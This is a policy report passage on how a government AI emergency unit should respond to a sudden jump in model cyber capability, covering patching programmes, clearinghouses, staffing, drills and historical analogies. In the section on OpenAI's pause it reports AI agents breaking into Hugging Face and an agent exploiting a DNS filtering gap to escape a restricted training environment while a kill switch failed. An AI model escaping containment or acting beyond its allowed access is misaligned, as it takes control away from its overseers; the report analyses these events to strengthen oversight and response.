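A response unit can do most of its useful work in the first two weeks without a legal order. It can warn the people who run critical systems, get defenders early access to the model and help speed up repairs. It can ask the developer to guard the model better and let fewer people use it, and it can tell allies and the public what it knows. These steps are worth taking before the facts are settled because they require few resources and officials can mostly undo them. Governments and companies tried several of them in 2026, with uneven results.

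### Early access through Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview in April, is the best-documented attempt so far to give defenders a head start. After a month, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

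Repairs to open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, went far more slowly. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that its models have found there. On 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Only 12% of the reported flaws had a patch. The number of patches had risen by about 200 in two months, and at that rate patching the rest would take more than three years. This estimate is crude because some of the reports are false alarms and some fixes aren't counted. But there are too few people to do the work. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, and only 1,862 of those had reached a maintainer. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

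Outsiders have questioned the figures. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic claimed 421 fixes in its summary but listed only 202 in its detailed ledger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that the company was asking for trust while withholding details. Anthropic has a fair reason to withhold them, since describing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Even so, a government should judge such a programme by the patches people install rather than the flaws a model finds.

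Mozilla did well because it could change its own code. Business customers could change theirs too, so they were able to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale. A small water company runs other people's software, so it can do little with a list of flaws. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, therefore recommends money and technical help for local utilities, small businesses and open-source projects.

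When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model but only $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It has since said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the fixes installed. A government that arranges the next programme should pay for maintainers' time from the first day.

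Anthropic began by limiting the model to a list of organisations. In October it moved to three tiers of access, and security teams now apply for the tier that suits their work. Tiers would be easier for a government to widen than a list, and easier to defend against accusations of favouritism if the entry conditions are public.

### Gold Eagle

In mid-July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse President Trump had ordered in June, with the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon in charge. It was supposed to stop participants from scanning the same code twice, confirm flaws, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches. According to The Record, a senior official promised that government and industry engineers would work together on the fixes.

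The plan had shrunk within a month. On 14 August, CISA described Gold Eagle as software that takes in AI-generated reports, confirms them and removes duplicates. Faegre Drinker describes the result as a sorting layer for VINCE, Carnegie Mellon University's existing platform for reporting flaws.

Officials do not appear to have explained the change, but the objections in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) suggest some likely reasons. Researchers usually report a flaw straight to whoever maintains the software, and a new federal office won't change that. The Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts, so reports could have waited for weeks or months. The Treasury had no history of working with the people who find and fix flaws. Industry had also just launched three similar projects.

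Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for handling software flaws, writes in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a valuable target for hackers. She also doubts that one office can rank repairs correctly for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency at once.

The narrowing was probably sensible. Removing duplicates spares maintainers some work, and the government could start quickly. But nobody took on the harder job of getting fixes written and installed, and Glasswing is stuck on the same problem. The security company Mandiant found in March that patches arrived, on average, seven days after attackers had a working exploit. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, thinks the government has an important role in telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. A response unit could do that with a small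 staff.

*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley, warned participants that the 2015 law protecting companies that share cyber threat information was due to expire on 30 September. A government should settle the status of that protection before an emergency, because few companies will report their worst security flaws while their lawyers are unsure whether they are protected.

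### Patching in a hurry

Fixing software flaws faster can also cause outages. The director of national intelligence blamed hurried patching of flaws that AI had found for an outage at the National Security Agency in the week of 11 to 17 November 2026. That week, outages also hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase and Apple, and a network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of US flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

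One confirmed case shows that a warning to "patch everything now" can shut down the systems it was meant to protect, though it does not show that fast patching is a mistake. A unit should tell operators to start with internet-facing machines, install each patch on a few of them first, and keep the old version ready to restore.

The government should also recommend measures that don't require a patch. Anthropic's advice in May included stricter default settings, two-factor authentication, and thorough logging. These measures matter most in the first two weeks, because the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average. Many flaws that defenders report on day 2 will therefore still be unpatched at the end of day 14.

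### OpenAI's pause

Only the developer can tighten security around its own model. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI first paused some training for two weeks, a step it announced in August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had until then closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". OpenAI extended monitoring to more workloads. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that it also set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of a concern.

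On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address book, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI says its new monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. In July the company had needed nine days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its agents. However, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed to stop the agent.

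OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026). The pause lasted until 1 October. Public products kept running, which was reasonable because the fault lay in the training environment. The company abandoned the training run in question. In October it also ended all internet access during frontier training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026).

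In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That covers only the last step. Based on the September timings, 18 minutes could pass before a person saw the alert, and that person would still have to decide to give the order. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alert and let the test continue. A response unit should therefore ask each developer for the total time from the first forbidden action to a complete stop. It should also watch a drill, since a kill switch may not work as described when it is needed.

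### The 1976 swine flu programme

In all of these examples, the response was too slow, too small or too hasty in the details. The American swine flu programme of 1976 is the standard example of a government committing too early to the whole response.

In January and February 1976, influenza spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Thirteen soldiers fell ill with a swine virus that scientists thought was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. Blood tests suggested that about 230 soldiers had caught it. Nobody found it spreading anywhere else. On 24 March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million.

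The virus never caused an epidemic. By August the southern hemisphere's winter was ending without one, but the programme went ahead. Vaccinations began on 1 October. Later that month, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after their injections, and several states suspended their clinics. When a programme vaccinates millions of old people, some will die the next day by chance, but officials had not prepared the public for that.

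The government stopped the programme on 16 December, after doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. By then it had vaccinated more than 40 million people. More than 500 vaccinated people developed the syndrome. Later analysis put the added risk at roughly one case per 100,000 vaccinations, which is small, but nobody turned out to need the vaccine's protection.

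Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg studied the swine flu vaccination programme for the government and concluded in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) that officials had decided more in March than they had to. Making the vaccine and injecting it were separate decisions, so the government could have ordered the doses in March, written down what evidence would justify using them, and reviewed the evidence in late summer.

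Officials had considered stockpiling the vaccine, but there was a serious argument against it. Influenza can cross a country faster than clinics can vaccinate people, and a dose takes about two weeks to work, so stockpiled vaccine might have come too late. David Sencer, who ran the Centers for Disease Control at the time, still argued thirty years later that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. That may justify preparing on thin evidence, but officials should still have set a date to reconsider, and by August the evidence had clearly changed.

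In an AI emergency, a unit can therefore draft an order, brief a judge and line up defenders on day 3, even if it imposes no restrictions until day 7, or ever.

### An invented case, hour by hour

In this hypothetical case, an outside evaluator phones the unit to report that a developer's unreleased model has taken over a hardened test network in 4 of 5 attempts, at about $200 an attempt. The developer plans to release the model in ten days. The case uses the illustrative three-level scheme of watch, alert and emergency.

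| Time | What is known | Who decides, and what | What would reverse it | Likeliest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | One evaluator's claim, with logs | The duty officer opens a watch, tells the national cyber agency in confidence and asks the developer to keep its records | The logs show that the model found leaked answers | Accepting the developer's reassurance as a check |
| Hour 6 | The developer confirms the runs, and the unit's own first run is still going | The unit's director asks the developer to cut the model's internet access and reduce its users from 300 to 40 | The unit's runs fail even with a large token budget | Warning thousands of operators on one unchecked report |
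| Hour 24 | The model took the unit's network in 6 of 8 runs, and the best model on sale in none | The director moves to an alert, warns critical sectors, briefs allies and asks for defenders to get access | A fault in the test network explains the result | Sending a warning without instructions |
| Hour 72 | A second kind of test agrees, but nobody has tested the safeguards | The responsible official answers "not yet" to a declaration and orders a 48-hour attack on the safeguards | The safeguards hold, so the level stays at alert | Settling the release date a week before it matters |
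| Day 7 | Testers found a jailbreak, and the official declared an emergency on day 5 | The official orders a seven-day hold on general release | A rival model on sale proves equally capable, or new safeguards stop the jailbreak | Letting repairs slow down because the model is on hold |
| Day 14 | New safeguards have held for a week, and 30 of 240 serious flaws have patches | The official lets the hold lapse, and the developer agrees to send all cybersecurity requests to an older model | Someone gets past the new safeguards | Extending the hold because nobody wants the blame for ending it |

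The requests at hour 6 are voluntary, but a developer might well agree to them. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted some internal work on an unreleased model in August because of its cyber risk. The unit can't expect to have much evidence of its own by hour 6. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on UK AISI's hardest network took more than five hours, so a similar test would have produced one result at most.

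The warning at hour 24 has to be something a tired hospital technician can act on. It might ask the hospital to take remote administration tools off the internet, require a second proof of identity for outside logins, check that backups can be restored, and put someone on watch overnight. It should also say that the model is not yet public, so that nobody panics and switches off a working system. Allies should get the same warning on the same day, with the test results but not the method of attack, because their hospitals run much of the same software. The makers of the products the model broke into should be the first defenders to get access to it.

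Thousands of people will have been warned, so the story will probably leak. The director should have a short public statement ready that separates what testers have confirmed from what they don't know, and gives the time of the next update. After Pittsburgh, it would also be wise to mention events that people are likely to misread. For example, some hospital will have an ordinary computer failure that week, and reporters will ask if the model caused it.

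The official gains nothing by deciding on the release at hour 72, when it is still a week away. Meanwhile, the unit's lawyers can draft the order and its written finding, and check that a legal power exists to issue the order. If the safeguards hold, the lawyers can file the draft unused.

The hold on day 7 delays the release by four days, from day 10 to day 14. At the invented cost of $2 billion a month used earlier, that delay costs about $270 million. If the possible loss is $10 billion and the chance of real danger is 87% based on two independent tests, the hold is worthwhile if it averts more than about 3% of the loss. If the tests share a flaw and the true chance is 39%, the hold must avert about 7%. Four days of repairs might not achieve that alone, but they probably would if they ended with working safeguards.

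By day 14 most of the flaws still have no patch, as expected from Glasswing's record. Waiting until all of them are patched would keep the model off the market for months. If ordinary customers' cybersecurity requests are sent to an older model, those customers can use the new one for everything else, while defenders keep full access.

### The same case with an open-weight model

If the developer has already posted the model's parameters online, the unit's testers can download them within the hour, so the first result may come sooner. Nearly everything else is harder, because officials can't limit who uses the model, hold the release or rely on safeguards. With no safeguards to wait for at hour 72, the official can declare an emergency as soon as the second test confirms the first result.

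This is no longer a remote possibility. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) describes two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7, as having Mythos-like capabilities.

The government should issue the warning publicly at hour 24, because secrecy would now mainly keep the news from defenders. It should also be blunter, telling operators of essential services to disconnect what they can and prepare to work without computers. The same article suggests that Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the US East Coast, may have suffered more from a 2021 ransomware attack because it had not properly planned for a manual shutdown and restart. It recommends the US military's practice of keeping three backups for every essential system. Few hospitals could afford that, but most could practice working on paper for a day.

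Defenders have some advantages. They can run the open model themselves without a contract, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 in July. The best closed models are usually some months ahead of open ones, so the director should ask their developers to offer them to software makers and utilities that day.

The most likely mistake is to spend the first two days trying to get the files removed. Officials should ask the main hosting sites once and then move on. A finding that older free models do just as well would reverse the response, because defenders would already have faced the same danger for some time and would need steady repairs more than an alarm. On day 14 there is no hold to lift, so the emergency should last until the most exposed operators have protected themselves or its 30 days run out.

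### Standing down and writing it up

The director should end measures one at a time, starting with the most burdensome. In the closed-model case, the hold ends on day 14. The limit on cybersecurity requests can end once the new safeguards have withstood two full weeks of attack, which would be day 21. The alert can last longer because it imposes little burden, and defenders have no reason to give up their access. Everyone who received the alert should be told when it ends and whether the danger was real, because operators who never hear how an alert turned out will take the next one less seriously.

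Someone outside the unit should then write an after-action report, within perhaps 60 days. Neustadt and Fineberg could be frank partly because they had not run the programme they were judging. The report should give the time of every call and decision, how probable officials judged the danger to be at each point, what each measure cost, and who should have received a warning but did not. The method of attack can go in a secret annex.

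The response will also need figures that someone else can check, unlike the two conflicting counts of Glasswing's fixes. Moussouris advises organisations starting a new programme to first record how fast they repair flaws, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the programme helped. A response unit can do this by collecting patching times from a sample of hospitals, utilities and software makers in a quiet month.

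False alarms should get a report too. If a fault in the test network had explained everything at hour 24, the unit would have lost a day of staff time but learned how quickly it could reach a developer on a Tuesday afternoon. The report should also make clear that the evaluator was right to call.

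## Where the unit sits, who staffs it and how it is tested

The unit needs someone on call at all hours who can understand an evaluator's warning about a dangerous model and reach a minister immediately. The organisation that hosts the unit affects what information the unit receives and how freely staff can pass it on.

### Five possible homes

| Home | Expertise | Access to secrets | Speed | Independence | Developers' trust |
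|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical institute, such as UK AISI | Best at testing models | Limited unless staff have clearances | Fast at testing, rarely staffed at night | Fair, if it may publish | Usually high |
| Intelligence agency, such as the NSA | Strong on cyber, thinner on biology | Best | Works at all hours | Weak, because it may want the capability | Mixed |
| Cyber or civil-emergency agency, such as CISA | Strong on defence, weaker on frontier models | Moderate | Works at all hours | Fair | Fair |
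| Centre of government, such as the White House | Little of its own | Good | Quickest to decide | Weakest | Depends on politics |
| New statutory body | Has to hire it | Has to negotiate it | Takes years to set up | Best, on paper | Unknown |

These ratings are judgements, but the events of April 2026 support some of them. CISA, which helps to protect critical infrastructure, was still waiting for access to Claude Mythos Preview when the NSA was already using it. The Treasury reached the banks on the first day, perhaps because it already had an office that works with financial firms. That office shares threat information with them and coordinates incident response, according to horizonlaunchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*.

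No single host institution does well on everything, so splitting the unit is probably best. The testers would work in the technical institute, the duty desk would be in an agency that already has a night shift, and a named official at the centre of government would make the large decisions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is an example of a partial mix. It deals openly with companies and the public, but its staff can see secret reporting because it belongs to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

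In a split arrangement, each office may assume that another is in charge. Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead institution for each class of crisis beforehand, which takes almost no resources. For a capability jump, the duty desk should be responsible for the case from the first call until the stand-down, even when others do most of the work.

A government can start with the split and put it into law later. A new statutory body would be best protected from political pressure, but it would need a law, a budget, a building and a hundred security clearances before it could start work.

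### The Super Intelligence Force

The newest American body is a committee at the centre of government. President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, with the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission at its head, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Its four leaders are:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it
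- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission
- Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who is building the incident reporting channel

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October. This began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which would end on 12 February 2027 (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). The task force's purpose is broader than responding to emergencies and includes preventing "overregulation" (AFP, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026).

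At its first meeting the force commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Stan adds that Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross will run a working group on the White House accord, the voluntary safety pledge that six companies signed in September.

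The force has since agreed deadlines with the six companies. By 31 December, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January, and the companies also aim to hold a board-level review by then. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

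This is fast for a committee, but the force is not a response unit. Nothing published so far gives it overnight staff, its own testers or written triggers, and its leaders all have other demanding jobs. It could be a good place to make decisions, since Clayton can call on the intelligence agencies and Kupor's office could speed up emergency hiring. Its weakness is that developers may not trust it, because a company in a dispute with the Pentagon, as Anthropic has been, would have to report its worst news to a Pentagon official.

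In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, the former NSA official Vinh Nguyen predicts that Clayton will let the six companies set up a self-regulatory body to write safety and incident-response standards. Clayton oversaw a similar body for stockbrokers when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nguyen warns that nobody will trust the companies if they alone define safety. An industry body could usefully standardise the format of reports, but it would be a poor choice to take a company's first call, because that company's competitors would help run it.

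### CAISI's money and its masters

CAISI is the obvious American home for the testers. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan has NIST, including CAISI, lead the effort to add AI to incident-response standards (Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The government hired a CAISI director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI still receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

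In October the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the science adviser Michael Kratsios (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report to one of its offices informally. Critics fear officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

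In an emergency, having testers work near the decision-maker saves hours. But an informal reporting line is a bad way to get that speed, because nobody outside the unit can tell who saw a result first or asked for a change. The testers should send each finding to the unit's director and an outside inspector at the same time. Officials could then still disagree with a finding, but they couldn't change it without the inspector knowing.

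A statute would help too. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte to put CAISI into law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. A fixed term for the director would also be worth adding after the turnover of 2026.

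### Britain and the European Union

Britain has better testers and an older crisis-response system, but the link between them is unclear. UK AISI is part of the science and technology department. In a serious emergency, a lead department runs the response, and the Cabinet Office brings ministers and agencies together in COBR, a committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. COBR can meet within hours, at any time of day, once somebody has decided there is an emergency.

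The national risk register treats AI as a chronic risk, one that worsens other problems over time, rather than a sudden event. Mengesha and colleagues think the only current route to planning for a sudden AI crisis is the National Capabilities Assessment, a review of the government's ability to respond to emergencies. The Cabinet Office led the 2026 review, which covered 23 capabilities. But Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out what departments would jointly need for AI.

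The European Union's AI Office already handles developers' incident reports. Under the AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can also send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level. Other governments should copy this, because it gives outsiders a recognised way to make officials consider a concern. The office is a regulator, though, and member states run most hospitals, police forces and power grids. The office could draw on the Commission's Emergency Response Coordination Centre, which handles disasters at all hours, for overnight cover.

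### Who takes the first call

| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely recipient of a developer's call | Michael's channel once it exists, or NIST, the NSA or CISA | UK AISI for a capability, the NCSC for a break-in | The AI Office |
| Who can bring the departments together | The White House | The Cabinet Office, through COBR | The Commission, with member states |
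| Public contact for a foreign government reporting a jump | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent |

The American row lists too many bodies. Hoefer points out that the task force and the three agencies handle different cases, and that the agencies concentrate on those where a model crosses a boundary by itself. An engineer dealing with an incident at midnight may not know which kind of case it is. More than 400 people attended NIST's May workshop on managing AI incidents, but in November NIST still listed clarifying who coordinates what as future work (NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026)). That item concerns developers, deployers and users, but the agencies have the same problem.

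The bottom row shows the more serious gap. AI has no equivalent of the national focal points that exchange outbreak alerts. The AI safety institutes of several countries have had a network since 2024, but it exists to compare testing methods. Nguyen wants the planned industry body to give allies such as UK AISI a forum, which would help with standards but would not alert officials in an emergency. OpenAI emailed a public tip-off inbox in Australia because it had no known contact there.

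Governments have already built such contact lists for related problems. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires each member state to name a contact available day and night to help with investigations. The United Nations opened a global directory of contacts for cyber incidents in 2024, and its staff send test messages to see who replies. A state could start by listing its AI duty desk in that directory. The desk should be able to send warnings as well as receive them, and should hold tear-line versions of secret reports ready for partners without clearances. An agreement among five or six countries with good testers would meet much of the need and wouldn't require a treaty.

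### Staff for the first night and the second week

Staffing one post at all hours takes about five people, and six is safer. A week has 168 hours, and an employee on a 40-hour week works about 33 of them after leave, illness and training (168 / 33 ≈ 5.1). The unit below is an illustration.

| Post | People |
|---|---|
| Duty officers, one on shift at all hours | 6 |
| Testers, one on shift at all hours | 12 |
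| Contacts for health, energy, finance and telecoms | 4 |
| Analysts for intelligence, chips and forecasts | 4 |
| Lawyers | 2 |
| Exercise planner | 1 |
| Director and deputy | 2 |
| Total | 31 |

Thirty-one people can handle the first two or three days of one emergency. After that they will be tired, and a second jump would overwhelm them, so the government would need outside experts. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity*, from November 2025, describes seven AI crises that could plausibly occur within two to five years. It finds that most of the relevant expertise lies outside government, that the capable federal teams are often small and overextended, and that hiring typically takes months, though experts would be needed within days.

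Existing laws allow quicker ways to bring in staff, such as borrowing them from universities or appointing short-term consultants, but long hiring timelines, security clearances and conflict-of-interest rules slow these down. The institute therefore proposes a National AI Reserve Corps, a pool of technical experts from different sectors who get their clearances in advance and join when the government calls. It also recommends faster clearances, recruiters who can judge technical skill, and "zero-hour" contracts that agencies sign beforehand and activate in an emergency.

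The reserve is a good idea, but many of the best candidates work for frontier developers, which will also want them in a crisis. Some would also have to test a competitor's model. A reserve of 100 people might supply only 40 when called, so the government should recruit enough members to allow for absences. Members also need to know the unit's test networks in advance, or they will spend their first day learning them. Two drills a year would be a reasonable condition of membership.

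### What it would cost

At an assumed $300,000 per person, including overheads, the 31 staff would cost $9.3 million a year, nearly all of CAISI's present budget. Another $8 million for test networks and computing and $2 million for drills and the reserve would bring the total to about $19 million. Most of the technical money would go on building new test networks, since running a test is cheap. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for $67–155 million a year would fund a much larger institute that does research as well as emergency work.

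WHO's experience suggests funding standing staff separately from emergencies. Before the West African Ebola epidemic, WHO had cut its budget for outbreak and crisis response from $469 million for 2012–13 to $228 million for 2014–15. Its outbreak staff were also spread across headquarters and autonomous regional offices.

WHO's members responded with two reforms. In 2015 they created the Contingency Fund for Emergencies, which can release money within about a day so that a team can leave before donors have answered. In 2016 they approved a Health Emergencies Programme with a single budget, workforce and line of command from headquarters to the affected country. The command structure was an improvement, but the fund relied on voluntary gifts and by the end of 2016 had raised only about a third of its $100 million target.

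An AI unit should copy the fund but finance it differently. The legislature can deposit a fixed sum, say $50 million, and top it up automatically each year. The director could spend the first $2 million on computing, maintainers' time or contractors without prior approval, but would have to account for it within 30 days. The unit should keep the fund even if it spends nothing from it for three years, because finance ministries look for savings in quiet years.

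### A top score before a bad pandemic

A government can have money, staff and a plan and still be unready. In October 2019 the first Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced the index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, compared with an average of 40.2, and Britain came second. Within months both countries had many deaths from COVID-19.

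Researchers then tested whether the scores had predicted how countries fared. Several early comparisons found no useful relationship, or found that countries with higher scores had reported more deaths. Those results were partly misleading, because rich countries tested more people and had older populations. A larger 2022 study in *The Lancet* by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators covered 177 countries and adjusted for such factors. Preparedness indices still did not explain infection rates, but trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections.

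Ledesma and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *BMJ Global Health*. They estimated excess deaths in 183 countries, corrected for age and under-reporting, and found that countries with higher scores tended to have lower mortality. Some of the researchers had helped build the index, which is a reason for caution, though the corrections were sensible. Even in their analysis, the United States did much worse than its score implied.

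So an index may be informative about countries in general and still be badly wrong about the country at the top. The American score was based on laboratories, plans and stockpiles, and couldn't capture whether officials would use them. The first official test kits also didn't work. The United States ranked near the bottom for access to healthcare, but strong marks elsewhere hid that warning in the total. A response unit shouldn't publish a single readiness score, because an average would make it look fairly good even if its testers were excellent but nobody answered the phone.

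### Exercise Cygnus

Britain had also tested its plans. In October 2016, about 950 officials, health workers and local emergency planners spent three days on Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic. The exercise's report concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and it listed 22 lessons. Among other problems, local planners doubted that social care could take the patients hospitals would need to discharge.

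By mid-2020, officials had completed work on only eight of the 22. Preparations for leaving the EU without a deal had drawn staff away from pandemic planning. The government did not publish the report until October 2020, after a newspaper had printed a leaked copy. Because of this secrecy, care homes and members of parliament could not ask why the gaps were still open, though secrecy alone did not cause the delay.

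Cygnus also began in the seventh week of the imagined pandemic, so the players never had to decide whether an unclear first report was serious, or try to stop the disease from spreading. The disease was influenza, which topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. British plans failed to anticipate a virus that people without symptoms would pass on. A smaller exercise in 2016, on the coronavirus disease MERS, had raised quarantine and contact tracing, but it had far less influence.

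American AI exercises have a similar gap. CISA's first, in June 2024, brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry, SecurityWeek reported. It covered incidents that endangered an AI system, the systems connected to it or their data, so a model that had become dangerously capable without an incident would have been outside its scope. CISA does at least publish lessons from its largest exercises. Its *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024) drew on observation of the players and on questionnaires afterwards.

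### Working out what a government would need

A unit that rehearses only one kind of crisis may be unprepared for a different one. In an August 2026 study, Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid this by starting from a varied set of scenarios and asking what a government would have to be able to do in each. They do not estimate how likely any of the scenarios is.

Their scenarios fall into four classes: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class they choose three yes-or-no features. In the cyber class, these are whether somebody intended the harm, whether access to the capability is concentrated, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Three features give eight combinations, and the team looked for a severe scenario to fit each one. The paper gives the total number of scenarios in the library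 as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

This guards against a mistake US emergency planners once made. Twelve of their 15 national preparedness scenarios were about terrorism, so the resulting list of capabilities also leaned heavily towards terrorism.

In the study, a capability is an action and its target, such as containing a deployed model. For each pairing of capability and scenario, the team first asks whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The team then rates the capability's effectiveness and harmful side effects on three-point scales.

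All but one of the 13 capabilities rated would usually need preparation. The gap between what scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control, compared with 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats. Existing institutions can do some of the work for biological and cyber threats. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If that is right, a unit with nine or ten of them might be little better off than a unit with none.

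Getting institutions moving ranked high under most rules but did badly under the one that counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, it qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model qualified in 32%. A unit that is very good at getting institutions moving but can't get a model switched off would therefore do poorly under that rule, despite doing well under most others.

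Governments should not use these percentages to decide a budget. The researchers did the few ratings themselves, and covering all 65 capabilities would take 65 × 28, or 1,820, pairings per rater. A different team would have chosen different scenarios. Leaving the scenarios unweighted doesn't make the result neutral either, because the most common kinds of scenario in the library will count most. The study also assumes a generally competent government, so it can show which capabilities a country would need but not which ones it has.

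The method is still useful on a small scale. A unit could pair eight scenarios with its 20 most important tasks and work through the 160 pairings in a few days with people from the agencies that would have to act. Its first drills should cover the tasks that nobody can perform.

### Drills that can go wrong

Drills are the only way to find out whether the people on a list can do the tasks assigned to them. *Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary in CyberScoop, argues that agencies need realistic, military-style exercises as well as checklists and response plans to find their blind spots. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise advise developers to rehearse detection, response, recovery and reporting. The unit and the developers should hold some of these exercises together, because many of the delays of 2026 arose between organisations.

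Drills can cause false public alarms. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent the whole state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile during an unannounced drill at a change of shift. The recorded message used for the drill had included both the word "exercise" and the phrase "this is not a drill". The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. An AI unit should run drills on a message system that can't reach the public, and have a correction written before each drill begins.

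In some drills, the right response should also be to do nothing. If every simulated event turns out to be a catastrophe, staff will learn to escalate everything.

The targets below are illustrative. Someone outside the unit chooses the time and the case.

| Test | How often | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced call to the duty desk at a random hour | Weekly | A trained officer answers within two minutes |
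| Call to the official who can declare an emergency, with the first choice unavailable | Quarterly | A person with authority is on the line within two hours |
| Sealed case: a model with a hidden cyber ability | Twice a year | First verified assessment within 24 hours |
| Sealed case: a false claim or a faulty test network | Twice a year | Testers find the fault before any alert goes out |
| Test warning to 50 hospitals, utilities and software makers | Twice a year | 40 confirm within 12 hours and can name their first step |
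| Test message to foreign contacts | Quarterly | Nine in ten reply within an hour |
| Repeat of a drill that exposed a fault | Within six months | The fault does not recur |

The test call should be weekly because a few answered calls are weak evidence that the desk is reliable. If a desk misses a fraction f of its calls, the chance that it answers all of n test calls is (1 − f)ⁿ. Twelve monthly calls, all answered, are still consistent at the usual 95% level with a desk that misses up to 22% of its calls. Fifty-two weekly calls, all answered, lower that limit to about 6%. Each call takes a minute, so there is no good reason to make them less often.

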